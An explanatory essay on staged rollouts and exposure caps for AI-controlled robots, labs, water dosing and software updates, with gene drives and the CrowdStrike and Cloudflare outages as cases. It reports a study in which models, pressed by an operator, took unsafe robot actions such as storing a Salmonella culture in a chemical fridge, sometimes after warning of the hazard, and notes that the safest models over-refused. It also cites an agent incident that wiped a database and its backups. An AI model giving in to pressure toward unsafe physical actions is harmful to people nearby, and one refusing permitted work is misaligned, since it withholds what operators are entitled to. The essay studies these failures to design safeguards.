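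|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Safety-rule violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The safety gain is large, but the staged process probably gives up much of the benefit of upgrading. Qin and colleagues expected it to preserve most of that benefit, but it kept only about a quarter of the improvement, 1.9 percentage points out of 7.4. This fraction is uncertain because the results varied so much between runs. The safety result is also uncertain. There were no unsafe activations in 90 rounds, but even if the rounds were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, and the researchers had designed the faults themselves.

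Shadow mode revealed 40% of the faults that the isolated simulation couldn't detect. When the researchers disturbed the robot after an upgrade, for example by delaying its signals, rollback worked in 79.8% of cases, which is low for a safety mechanism.

### A certificate that survives the update

Regulators and operators may identify a certified robot by a hash, a short code calculated from a description of the system. Ordinary canary tools include the software version in that description, so every update changes the hash and might require a new certificate. *ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, calculates the hash from the names of the robot's skills, its safety rules and a few other fixed items, but leaves out the version of each skill. Upgrading "grasp" from version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0 therefore leaves the hash unchanged, but adding a new skill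 or editing the safety rules changes it.

During the canary, the system marks the new version as provisional. If the canary succeeds, a single step makes that version active and clears the mark. If the software crashes partway through, the system clears the mark and keeps the old version. The code never changed in 100 canary cycles on a simulated arm or in 50 deliberate crashes.

That result confirms that the bookkeeping works, but not that the updated robot is safe. A new grasping skill that crushes what it picks up would have the same identifying code as the gentle one it replaced, even though the certificate was based on tests of the old skill. A stable code helps keep a robot's records together, but a certificate should also list the exact versions tested or set tests that each new version must pass, as the FDA's change control plans do.

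Both sets of experiments took place in simulators, and *ICAN-DEPLOY* leaves large physical rollouts to later work. Simulated trials are quick. The pre-activation checks in *Governed Capability Evolution* take two to five seconds per upgrade with simulated physics. On a real arm, if one grasp takes 30 seconds, the 3,000 fault-free trials needed to rule out a fault rate of one in 1,000 take 25 hours. That is practical for one skill, but the trials also wear out the arm and the objects. However, a grip that slips on real glass could pass in a simulator that models friction incorrectly.

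Physical tests would also have to cover the switch between versions, when the arm may be holding a heavy part above someone's hands. Qin and colleagues cite a separate system that can replace control code without interrupting a loop that runs 1,000 times a second. Unless a fault makes waiting more dangerous, it seems safer to change versions between jobs, when the gripper is empty and the arm is at rest in a position both versions can start from.

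## What can be tested in stages in an automated laboratory, and what cannot?

In an automated laboratory, an AI may choose what goes into a flask as well as how a robot handles it. The contents matter because dropping a flask of a dangerous culture does far more harm than dropping one of water. Scientists often work in stages already, simulating an experiment and then trying it in small quantities before making more. But some hazards appear only in the larger batch, and some effects cannot be produced on a small scale.

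### Recipes by GPT-5, robots by Ginkgo

OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston that belongs to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to cut the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of chemicals and cell extract instead of in living cells. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts, robots mixed them and measured the protein, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

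Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report testing 29,527 recipes in six rounds over six months. The best made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. These are the companies' own results, and Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) notes that the paper had not been peer reviewed. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says the work covered one protein and still needed people to handle ingredients and improve procedures.

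Apparently, scientists did not approve each experiment individually. A program checked every design for permitted ingredients, volumes, controls and layout, and in two of the rounds the team picked at random from the designs that passed. Ginkgo's staff kept control in other ways, by writing all the instructions for the robots and deciding which of GPT-5's suggested new ingredients to buy.

After the robots had run 480 of GPT-5's plates, the team found that two had fundamental flaws. In one, GPT-5 had tried to change a fixed volume and overfilled the wells, so the team added a check for that error. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with two sugars and none of the other ingredients GPT-5 was supposed to add. Two flawed plates in 480 are compatible with a true rate as high as 1.3%. That rate would be unacceptable for prescriptions, but here each flaw wasted one plate, whose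 384 wells were meant to hold less than 8 millilitres in total.

Other laboratories divide the work differently. *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* (R&D World) describes a system at an American national laboratory in which a person reviews each procedure before the robot starts. The robot fully carried out two of the five test experiments. *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* (Asharq Al-Awsat) reports that a system called PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, within limits that scientists had set.

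At that pace, people can more realistically approve limits for a whole series of measurements, as *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) proposes. In its design, an AI selects measurements within those limits, while the laboratory's own software keeps control of the instruments.

### Simulating an operation first

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, treats each physical operation like a database transaction. The software records the AI's request, reserves the equipment and reads the sensors. It then simulates the operation and checks the result against limits on temperature, pressure and chemical compatibility. The simulation covers the whole operation because a mixture can overheat before it reaches a safe final temperature. The machines start only after the operation passes these checks, and they stop if the sensor readings differ too much from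 the simulation.

The sensor readings matter because the same procedure can be safe or dangerous depending on the state of the equipment. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) observes that many hazards arise when a program runs without checking that state. For example, a machine that seals sample plates can stay hot enough to burn someone after it has finished.

If a request fails in simulation, the software can cancel it before the robot does anything. *Safe-SDL* also includes rollback for operations that fail halfway, but rollback can't separate two liquids the robot has already mixed. The simulator is least reliable for reactions nobody has tried, because there is no good data on them, and those are the reactions for which the laboratory is most useful.

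The framework would give an AI more autonomy in steps, typically after hundreds of successful operations, and take it away automatically after an incident. By the rule of three, 300 operations without a failure rule out only failure rates above 1%. That may be enough evidence for moving harmless liquids between plates, but it's far too little for running a reaction that could explode.

### Why a larger batch can run away

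A small experiment may not even predict the yield of a larger one. Smith and colleagues tested 20 microlitres of each recipe in plates with small wells, plates with larger wells and tubes. One recipe produced 0.29 grams of protein per litre in the small wells, 0.66 in the larger ones and 3.04 in tubes, probably because the containers let in different amounts of oxygen. Among the six best recipes, the one with the highest yield in small wells had the second lowest in tubes.

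A more dangerous change is that larger vessels are harder to cool. A reaction produces heat throughout its volume but loses it mainly through the vessel's walls. If a vessel becomes ten times as wide and ten times as tall, its volume grows 1,000-fold but its wall area only 100-fold, so each litre has a tenth as much wall to cool it. The mixture gets hotter, which speeds up most reactions and makes them produce heat even faster.

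Suppose a 100-millilitre batch sits in coolant at 20°C and settles at 25°C. The reaction doubles in speed for every 10°C, and larger vessels have the same shape and the same coolant. A batch of *V* millilitres settles at the temperature *T* where it loses heat as fast as it produces it:

2^((*T* − 25)/10) = [(*T* − 20)/5] × (100/*V*)^(1/3)

| Batch | Wall area per litre, compared with 100 ml | Temperature at which it settles |
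|---|---|---|
| 100 ml | 100% | 25.0°C |
| 200 ml | 79% | 27.5°C |
| 300 ml | 69% | 30.7°C |
| 400 ml | 63% | None; it keeps heating until an ingredient runs out or the vessel fails |

The equation has no solution above roughly 340 millilitres, but a team that looked only at the first three temperatures would probably expect about 34°C at 400 millilitres. Cautious steps therefore give little warning of the limit, and a tenfold step from 100 millilitres would exceed it.

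The small batch is still valuable if chemists use it to measure the heat released and how that changes with temperature. They can then calculate the limit before making more. They can also add one ingredient slowly, so that it reacts as it arrives, or use many small reactors instead of one large one. PoLARIS ran its reactions in droplets, which have a large surface area for their volume.

*Safe-SDL* proposes a control rule for keeping a reaction within its limits. In a simple version, the temperature may rise each minute by at most a fixed fraction of the margin left below the limit. With a limit of 100°C and a fraction of 10%, a mixture at 60°C may warm by 4°C a minute, and one at 90°C by only 1°C. The controller changes the AI's command only as much as the rule requires. But *Safe-SDL* assumes that the controls can influence the temperature enough to keep to the rule. In the 400-millilitre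 batch the cooling is too weak, and once all the ingredients are in the vessel there may be no command that satisfies the rule, so the gate has to stop that batch before it starts.

### Tests of an AI's judgement in the laboratory

A gate can block only the hazards that someone has specified, so catching the rest depends on the AI's judgement. Written tests suggest that models have considerable knowledge of laboratory safety but apply it less reliably. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models that are now old. The best answered about 87% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, but none scored above 70% at identifying the hazards in a described scene.

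*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with photographs from a robot's cameras. It divided 164 tasks into four levels of risk, at which a robot should proceed, check its work, stop and alert someone, or refuse. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 scored 76% and humans scored 92%. When they had to identify the hazards and plan the work themselves, GPT-5.2 had a safety score of 54% and humans had 87%.

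Newer models have come closer to trained scientists on some judgements. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 756 questions, based on real laboratory records, about what had happened in an experiment and what to do next. Eight models scored between 29% and 46%. The low scores partly reflect strict marking, since people also scored low. On a subset of 100 questions, five participants with PhDs averaged 46%, five undergraduates averaged 31% and the best model scored 44%.

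A model that gives good advice may act differently when it controls a robot. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models ordinary instructions in scenes that contained a hazard. In one scene, an operator asks the robot to put everything that needs to stay cold into the fridge, but one item is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is for chemicals. If the model declined, the operator pressed it up to three times. Across eleven laboratory and household tasks, models chose the unsafe action in 14% of trials when they answered in a chat and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. For the laboratory tasks alone, the rate rose from 14% to 42%.

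The increase came from the three models whose weights are public. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, while the two GPT models stayed at or below 10% in every setting. There were only eleven tasks, and the robot stage was run entirely in simulation, so these percentages may not match those in a real laboratory. But they are good evidence that a chat test is a poor first stage for a robot, because a model that passes it can still fail badly at the next stage.

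Teaching models more safety facts might not help much. In 55% of the unsafe trials in which the model issued commands step by step, its output contained a warning about the hazard before it acted. A separate program could stop the robot whenever such a warning appears, but it would miss the 32% of those trials with no mention of the hazard. It would also stop some harmless work, and Alt found that the safest models were already overcautious.

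### An effect that grows after release

Every stage so far relies on the batch staying the size the laboratory made it, but a living organism can multiply. A gene drive is a genetic change that offspring inherit more often than usual, so it can spread through a wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills more than half a million people a year.

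Suppose a region has a million mosquitoes, and the number that carry the change doubles each generation. The time until all of them carry it is about

generations = log₂(population / number released)

Spreading through the whole population takes about seven generations after a release of 10,000 mosquitoes, or 1% of the population, and about 13 after a release of 100. Real spread slows down towards the end, but the smaller release still only delays the result. A feature flag can hold a new program at 1% of customers because the program doesn't spread from them to the other 99%.

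A change that dies out behaves differently. If each carrier leaves on average *R* carriers in the next generation, and *R* is below 1, then

total carriers over time = number released / (1 − *R*)

For 100 mosquitoes, the total is 200 if *R* is 0.5 and 1,000 if *R* is 0.9. If *R* is 1 or more, the formula sets no limit on the total. A staged release therefore needs an *R* well below 1, because a small error in estimating an *R* close to 1 can turn a harmless trial into a permanent change.

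### Self-limiting versions and the WHO's four phases

Several proposals are meant to make a small stage possible again. In some designs, the change loses its ability to spread after a number of generations. In others, it spreads only if carriers exceed a certain share of the population, so it should die out if only a few carriers stray. Both make a trial safer but less informative, because a release below the threshold can't show what would happen above it.

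Field releases have mostly used simpler insects without gene drives. Alliance for Science's *WHO issues new guidelines for GM mosquito R&D* (2021) reports that the company Oxitec was testing males in Brazil and the United States whose modification lasts for a while and then disappears. The Florida Keys releases began that April (Healio, 2021). The research group Target Malaria released sterile males once in Burkina Faso, partly to prepare local staff for later trials. Such releases can test breeding, transport and monitoring but provide little evidence about a change that persists.

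The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends four phases of testing in its *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes, second edition* (2021). GeneConvene Virtual Institute's *What is the WHO recommended phased testing pathway for genetically modified mosquitoes?* describes how the first two phases confine the insects.

| Phase | What it permits | What limits exposure |
|---|---|---|
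| 1 | Indoor studies in laboratories and small cages | Walls, cages and procedures against escape |
| 2 | Larger tests in big outdoor cages or at isolated sites | Cages, or barriers such as distance and water |
| 3 | Open releases, with measurements of mosquitoes and sometimes of disease | The number released, if the change cannot sustain itself |
| 4 | Routine use with continued monitoring, if national authorities agree | Little |

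These phases resemble those of a drug trial, except that a drug doesn't pass from one patient to the next. Phase 3 is a genuinely small stage for sterile males, but for a gene drive that can spread from a few insects it may be the start of phase 4, whatever the organisers intend. A phase 2 trial at an isolated site carries the same risk if one mosquito can leave by boat.

The decision about wide use therefore has to come before the first release outside a cage. GeneConvene Virtual Institute's *Guidance framework for testing of genetically modified mosquitoes*, which describes the first edition of the WHO guidance, says that gene-drive tests should begin under physical confinement. As of May 2021, nobody had tested gene-drive mosquitoes in the wild. *WHO issues new guidance for research on genetically modified mosquitoes*, from the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, says that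 the second edition has clearer criteria for moving between phases. For gene drives, the most important criteria are those for the first release outside a cage.

A gene drive would also be hard to roll back. Researchers have proposed releasing a second drive to overwrite the first, but the second would spread on its own too, and it might not restore the original population.

### When to contain and when to refuse

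Staging works when the size of the first stage limits the total effect. If the effect can grow without anyone making another decision, containment has to limit it instead, and containment needs a much better record than a canary does. Suppose a cage has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape each month. A project that runs 20 cages for five years, or 1,200 cage-months, has a 70% chance of at least one escape (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰). To show by observation alone that the monthly chance is below 1 in 100,000, the project would need 300,000 cage-months without an escape. Several barriers together can be more reliable than any single cage, provided they don't share a weakness such as one careless procedure.

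The same distinction should decide what an AI may do in a laboratory. Ginkgo could let GPT-5 design 480 plates with little supervision because a cell-free mixture can't reproduce. If the wells held an organism that could spread outside the laboratory, a check on volumes would offer almost no protection, since a microlitre might be enough to start the spread. A laboratory should keep such material out of the AI's inventory, or in a separate facility where people authorise each use. Relying on the AI to refuse would be a weaker safeguard, given how often some of Alt's models gave in to an operator.

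A laboratory's managers shouldn't decide alone on an open release of gene-drive mosquitoes, because the mosquitoes cross borders and may expose people in countries that never agreed to it. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Risk Assessment* (2024) describes international work on guidance for assessing these mosquitoes, but the guidance is voluntary. Refusing a release also does harm, since malaria continues in the meantime. Governments may reasonably decide that a release is worth the risk, but they should decide as though the mosquitoes would reach the whole region on the first day.

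## What limits on exposure would keep one mistake from becoming a catastrophe?

People can limit the damage from a mistake in software that runs pumps or vehicles by limiting how many machines it controls, even when nobody knows how likely the mistake is. This is possible because the software doesn't spread by itself. A gene drive, by contrast, can spread from a few insects, so nobody can keep its release small.

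### A limit that needs no failure rate

Risk formulas usually start with a probability. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), for example, multiplies the chance of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", meaning how much the action can reach. The chance is the hardest of these to measure, and it grows with use. If an AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful action at each step, the chance of at least one in 10,000 steps is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. For a system that will run for years, it is safer to assume that the mistake will happen. Then

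worst loss = number exposed before anyone can intervene × worst harm to each

and the largest exposure to allow is

exposure cap = largest acceptable loss / worst harm to each

*The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that when AI controls physical equipment, a stop command that arrives seconds late may come after the harm. The number of people exposed should therefore include everyone the version reaches before a stop command could help, which can be a lot of people.

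### Forty water utilities

Suppose a company's model sets the chemical doses for 40 water utilities, each with 50,000 customers. Updating them all at once exposes 2 million people to the new version, while updating one utility at a time exposes only 50,000 at first. If the update made the water undrinkable, 50,000 people would need about 150,000 litres of drinking water a day, or five loads for a 30,000-litre tanker. Two million people would need 200 loads a day, and none of the 40 utilities would have clean water to share.

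Engineers can base the cap on exposure on the worst harm the equipment can do. Suppose the strongest dose the pumps can deliver would kill one customer in 100, and the government will not accept a mistake that could kill more than 1,000 people. The cap is then 1,000 / 0.01 = 100,000 people, or two utilities. With smaller pumps, whose strongest dose would kill one customer in 2,000, the cap rises to 2 million people, which covers all 40 utilities. Smaller pumps might well cost less than a long staged release, and they also limit the harm if a tired operator makes a mistake.

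This calculation replaces an unknown failure rate with an estimate of the worst harm, which can also be wrong. Still, engineers can measure a pump's capacity, but not a very small failure rate in a model released last month. A smaller pump doesn't prevent doses that are too low, so the utilities would also need alarms that don't rely on the model.

Each stage has to last long enough for the harm to show, so the slower the harm is to appear, the slower the expansion must be. Whether anyone can undo the harm should determine who approves the next stage. The table assumes that two utilities change at a time, which means 20 batches with 19 waits between them.

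| What the model doses | First sign of a mistake | Stage, with time to decide | Wait before the last batch | Can anyone undo the harm? | Who should approve each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon that removes bad tastes | Complaints within a day | 2 days | 38 days | Yes, by flushing the pipes | The utility's operators |
| Disinfectant | Illness within 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 13 months | Partly; most patients recover | The utility and the health authority |
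| A chemical that keeps lead from dissolving out of old pipes | Lead in children's blood after 6 months | 7 months | 11 years | No | A public authority, after hearing from residents |

If a mistake only makes the water taste bad, the utility will have to apologize to its customers, and its operators can decide how many people to expose to that risk. Lead can permanently harm a child whose parents have never heard of the company, so a public authority has to set the limit on behalf of families who can't be asked one by one.

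Eleven years is too long. The company could shorten it by testing tap water for lead every week, because how lead gets from pipes into tap water and then into blood is well understood. If the company can't find a reliable early sign, it should probably leave that chemical under conventional control.

The cap still applies after the last batch, when one version serves 2 million people. A rare event, such as a flood that muddies every river in the region, could then trigger the same fault at all 40 utilities on one day. Months without a flood provide no evidence about whether it would. To limit the harm from such faults, the utilities need physical limits on the dose or different controllers in different places.

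### Limits for hazardous plants

Regulators of dangerous factories have faced a similar question for decades, and some of their limits cap the risk to each person. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from the British workplace safety regulator HSE, puts the highest tolerable risk of death for a member of the public at 1 in 10,000 a year. Such a limit does not restrict how many people are exposed, because each water customer runs the same risk whether an update goes to one utility or to 40.

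HSE therefore has a separate criterion for large accidents. It regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from industrial sites on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. It reflects what one government accepted, and HSE calls it a guideline that applies directly only to major industrial installations.

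HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document for inspectors that HSE has since withdrawn, extends this point to other sizes of accident. It assumes that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises, so that

frequency × deaths = 50 / 5,000 = 0.01 a year

The table applies this to the water example, with one death per 100 customers. The last column uses the rule of three.

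| Accident | Highest tolerable frequency | Accident-free years needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths | 1 in 5,000 years | 15,000 |
| 500 deaths (one utility) | 1 in 50,000 years | 150,000 |
| 20,000 deaths (all 40) | 1 in 2 million years | 6 million |

Engineers at a chemical plant estimate a frequency of once in 15,000 years from long records of valves, alarms and operators. Nobody has such records for a new version of an AI model, so its developer can't supply the estimate that a limit on frequency requires.

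Hong Kong's rules come closer to an exposure cap. *Hazard to Human Life Assessment*, part of an environmental study there, describes a cut-off at 1,000 deaths that applies even to accidents as rare as once in a billion years. In practice, if an accident at a plant might kill more than 1,000 people, the developer can hardly defend the plant by arguing that the accident is unlikely.

A numerical limit still needs enforcement. When HSE wrote the guidance for inspectors, its policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, meaning risks of many deaths at once without a high risk to any one person. Estimates from around 2009 suggest that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded the criterion.

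AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards once a model can do certain things, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). A model that doses water has the same capabilities at one utility as at 40, so these thresholds don't limit its exposure. Many developers also judge marginal risk, the increase over some baseline. This could hide a large total risk, because expanding from 39 utilities to 40 adds less than 3% to the number of people exposed.

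### Stages that the law already requires

California requires robotaxi companies to test with a safety driver, then without one, before they apply to carry the public commercially. The minimum test distances in the new regulations total 100,000 miles for a car and a million for a heavy truck, according to Inside Global Tech. A million miles without a serious crash would rule out only serious crash rates above about one per 333,000 miles.

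These gates set the order of the stages and the minimum evidence required, but they don't cap fleet size. The California DMV can limit a company's fleet when public safety requires it, and it can restrict where the cars go, as it did in its freeway order to Waymo. Unless it uses that power, a company that has passed the last gate can keep adding cars. The new rules may do more to speed up intervention. Emergency officials can now close an area electronically, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars out. That helps only if the cars can still move, and many could not during San Francisco's blackout.

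After the San Francisco blackout, Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings both called for requiring further permits once a robotaxi fleet passes a certain size, to check that the operator can handle a large-scale failure. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Waymo had over 2,500 cars at the time.

A regulator could calculate that size from the operator's own numbers. In the earlier example of a blackout, remote staff could answer 50 requests a minute and each moving car sent one every five minutes, so a lasting queue can form only above 50 × 5 = 250 cars. The operator's first permit could therefore cover 250 cars, and the operator would have to complete a drill with a larger fleet to get a permit for that size. If it later cut its remote staff, the permitted fleet would shrink.

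The EU AI Act's *Article 60a* (2026), added by the Digital Omnibus on AI amendments, lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in products such as cars, trains and aircraft. The Act requires the company and the national authority to agree on a plan that states the test's area, population and duration. It sets no maximum area or number of people, so the protection depends on what the authority negotiates. A test can last six months and be extended once for another six, which is too short to detect harm that takes two years to appear.

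Article 60, which sets the Act's ordinary conditions for real-world tests, also requires that people can reverse or disregard the AI's decisions. Article 60a leaves that condition out. This is understandable, since nobody can reverse a car's decision to brake, but the omission makes the agreed scope of the test more important.

### Withdrawing a model that others depend on

The cap limits the harm from leaving a faulty model on, but turning the model off can also harm people who have come to rely on it. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe how a developer that controls access to its model can prepare for this. The developer can block some users, slow the model down, remove features, ban certain uses or shut the model down completely. They warn that a full shutdown may cost lives or do serious economic harm in some industries, and they expect dependence to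 grow as more customers adopt a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products had been built on them. A model that has dosed a region's water for two years would be much harder to remove.

Most of the preparation has to happen before anything goes wrong:

- Customers whose work affects safety should have a fallback, such as an older model, conventional software or human operators, and the contract should require it.
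- Contracts that promise a minimum of working hours should exempt emergency withdrawals. Otherwise the developer has a financial reason to bring a dangerous model back early.
- The plan should name who can order a withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues cite Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can stop production.
- Some withdrawals should be automatic. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in less than an hour.

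O'Brien and colleagues also suggest an allowlist, which keeps the model running for essential customers while everyone else loses access. This makes sense if other customers are misusing the model, but it could be the wrong choice if the model is faulty. In one of their hypothetical cases, essential customers keep access but still get unrelated answers to about 15% of their requests. A water utility in that position would be better off if it stopped using the model before other customers did, provided its fallback works.

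The fallback creates a second limit on exposure. Suppose that after a withdrawal the old controller fails to start at 10% of utilities, and the company has two crews that can restore dosing by hand before anyone is harmed. Withdrawing the model from all 40 would leave about four utilities without dosing, and the crews could help only two. On average, the company can safely withdraw the model from

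crews / chance that a fallback fails = 2 / 0.1 = 20 utilities

If operators get out of practice and the chance rises to 20%, the limit falls to 10 without any change in the AI. Regular rehearsals would reveal the rise. The company should also allow a margin, because a shared fault could make all the old controllers fail together.

A limit on exposure also has to keep the fallback out of the AI's reach. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses an incident in which a company lost both its database and its backups because one mistake could reach both. A water utility could keep the old controller on site, with its own power supply and no login for the model.

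### One model under many licences

A limit on each firm can fail when many firms use the same model. HSE's criterion applies to a single industrial activity, such as everything one company controls at one location, so the 40 waterworks count as 40 activities, each with its own allowance.

Suppose 40 waterworks share a model, and each could have an accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years, the highest tolerable frequency. If the accidents are independent, one will happen somewhere about every 125 years. If they all come from a fault in the shared model, they will happen together once in 5,000 years and kill 2,000 people. HSE's limit, extended to larger accidents, allows one of that size only once in 200,000 years. The shared model would therefore exceed the limit 40-fold, even though each utility on its own complied with it.

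The remedy is to count everyone who depends on one version of a model, whichever firm serves them. The developer can often do this, and O'Brien and colleagues list a cap on a model's total users or applications as one possible tool. Counting through the developer doesn't work for models that anyone can download and run, which their plan excludes. The water regulator could instead require each utility to register its model and version, then add up the customers. This is more practical for waterworks, hospitals and robotaxi fleets than for chatbots, because they already answer to regulators. Products built on the same underlying model should count together until tests show that they rarely fail together.

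### Effects outside the count

Even a correct customer list can understate exposure. A waterworks with 50,000 customers may discharge its waste into a river that supplies 300,000 people downstream. If a model assigned to one utility has a password that works at all 40 utilities, one mistaken command could affect 2 million people.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* compares unused permissions of this kind to credit that a bank has promised but not yet paid out. Banking rules count part of that credit as exposure, because borrowers may draw on it in a crisis. It seems safer for a worst-case cap to count everything the model can reach. The company can reduce that reach by giving each utility its own password and requiring a person to authorise any action outside the model's own utility. Telling the model to stay within its own utility doesn't reduce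 what it can reach, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the same point about warnings in prompts.

Narrow permissions can deprive an AI system of information it needs. The same work describes this happening to one organisation's AI agents, which made decisions from incomplete information. A dosing model confined to one utility might not detect a chemical spill upstream. Letting it read every utility's sensors but control only one set of pumps would avoid that problem without raising the number of people it can poison.

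### The price of waiting

Caps on exposure delay benefits as well as harms. Tighter limits also reduce what an AI can accomplish, so *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends the tightest containment that still lets it do its job. For the water utilities, the benefits lost to delay can be estimated.

Suppose a new version of the disinfectant model would prevent one illness a year for every 1,000 customers. Updating two utilities every three weeks leaves people on the old version for a total of about 1.1 million person-years, so the delay costs about 1,100 illnesses. Now suppose a bad version would make one customer in 20 ill before anyone noticed. Released everywhere, it would harm 100,000 people, compared with 5,000 in a first batch of two utilities. The stages are worth the delay if

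chance of a bad version > 1,100 / 95,000 = 1.2%

This holds only if the fault shows in the first batch. If it does, a developer that can't confidently put the chance below 1.2% should accept the delay. Doubling the number of utilities at each stage would reduce the illnesses caused by the delay to about 400, but later stages would then expose more people at once than the cap of two utilities allows.

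The result changes if the old system is already failing. If its dosing let through a parasite that made one customer in 100 ill every week, the same delay would lead to about 570,000 illnesses, far more than the stages could prevent. Telling residents to boil their water might still allow time for the first stage.

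## Why do emergencies lead organisations to skip the stages?

In an emergency, everyone can see the harm a delay causes, while the fault that a stage might catch is only a possibility. Organisations that expect emergencies therefore often keep a fast path for releasing to every machine at once, and their staff can easily start using it for releases that aren't urgent.

### CrowdStrike's two channels

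CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack. Adam Meyers told the US Congress on the company's behalf that its method is to observe, decide and act faster than the attacker (*Testimony of Adam Meyers*, 2024). The company still released new versions of the Falcon software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind.

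CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 data files a day describing new kinds of attack, and sent each to all customers in one session rather than in stages, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the record of a hearing. That is about 4,000 updates a year, and few can have been emergencies. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the faulty update of July 19, 2024 as part of regular operations. The update was meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques, so an hour's delay would probably have done little harm.

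CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. Each file fills in a template. One template had 21 fields, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. This did no harm while the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because Falcon then didn't try to read the missing value. The tests and the first four live uses of the template all had a wildcard there. On July 19, a new file required a specific match in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's checking program checked the file as if 21 values would be supplied, and passed it. Falcon then tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed.

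CrowdStrike lists the earlier successes among its reasons for trusting the new file. But those successes provided no evidence about the 21st field, just as miles driven on open freeway provide no evidence about how a vehicle handles closed lanes.

The company sent out the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, which was under 1% of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The withdrawal protected machines that connected later, but many of the crashed ones couldn't restart properly to receive the correction. Technicians had to repair them by hand until CrowdStrike introduced an automated method on July 22. About 99% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online by July 29, ten days after the withdrawal.

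Hospitals cancelled operations, and some emergency call systems failed. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* describes a 2025 study in JAMA Network Open that found disruption at at least 759 US hospitals. The researchers had been regularly probing internet-facing hospital systems. They counted 1,098 disrupted services, of which 239 dealt directly with patients and 169 supported hospital operations. The study doesn't show how many patients were harmed, and its method couldn't detect failures on computers reachable only from inside a hospital. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* reports that 45,000 computers crashed at that hospital group and staff switched to paper records.

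A canary would almost certainly have caught this fault, because the crash was obvious and came the next time Windows sent Falcon a routine notification. Ten minutes on 1,000 machines would probably have been enough. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages, and CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec* quotes Meyers as saying, "we are now treating the content updates as code". Customers can also delay the files, and the company can't override their choice. Delaying them protects a hospital from the next faulty file, but leaves it without the newest defences if an attack has already begun.

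Another security company, Symantec, had crashed its customers' machines with a faulty update in 2007. It responded by releasing updates incrementally and adding a way for machines to return automatically to a working state. CrowdStrike had gone a decade without such an incident, which may have made Symantec's experience easy to overlook.

### Cloudflare's off switch

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and screens it for attacks. In December 2025, it was protecting customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building web pages. To do this, its servers had to inspect up to 1 megabyte of each request instead of 128 kilobytes, and engineers released this change gradually.

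During the rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off, using a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) gives the times for December 5:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | Engineers turn off the tool |
| 08:48 | The change has reached the whole network |
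| 08:50 | Automatic alerts go off |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the change |
| 09:12 | Service is back to normal |

For about 25 minutes, websites accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors. The engineers had followed the standard procedure for this off switch, which had worked many times, but nobody had used it on a rule that runs other rules. The older server software skipped the rule as instructed, then failed when it tried to read the rule's missing result. If the change had gone to 1% of servers first, about 0.28% of traffic would have failed.

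Withdrawing a capability quickly is therefore safe only if someone has already tested the system without it. Waymo's cars had driven millions of miles on ordinary streets before the company suspended freeway driving, whereas Cloudflare's servers had never run with this rule off. A plant operator should test each capability's off switch on one machine well before an emergency.

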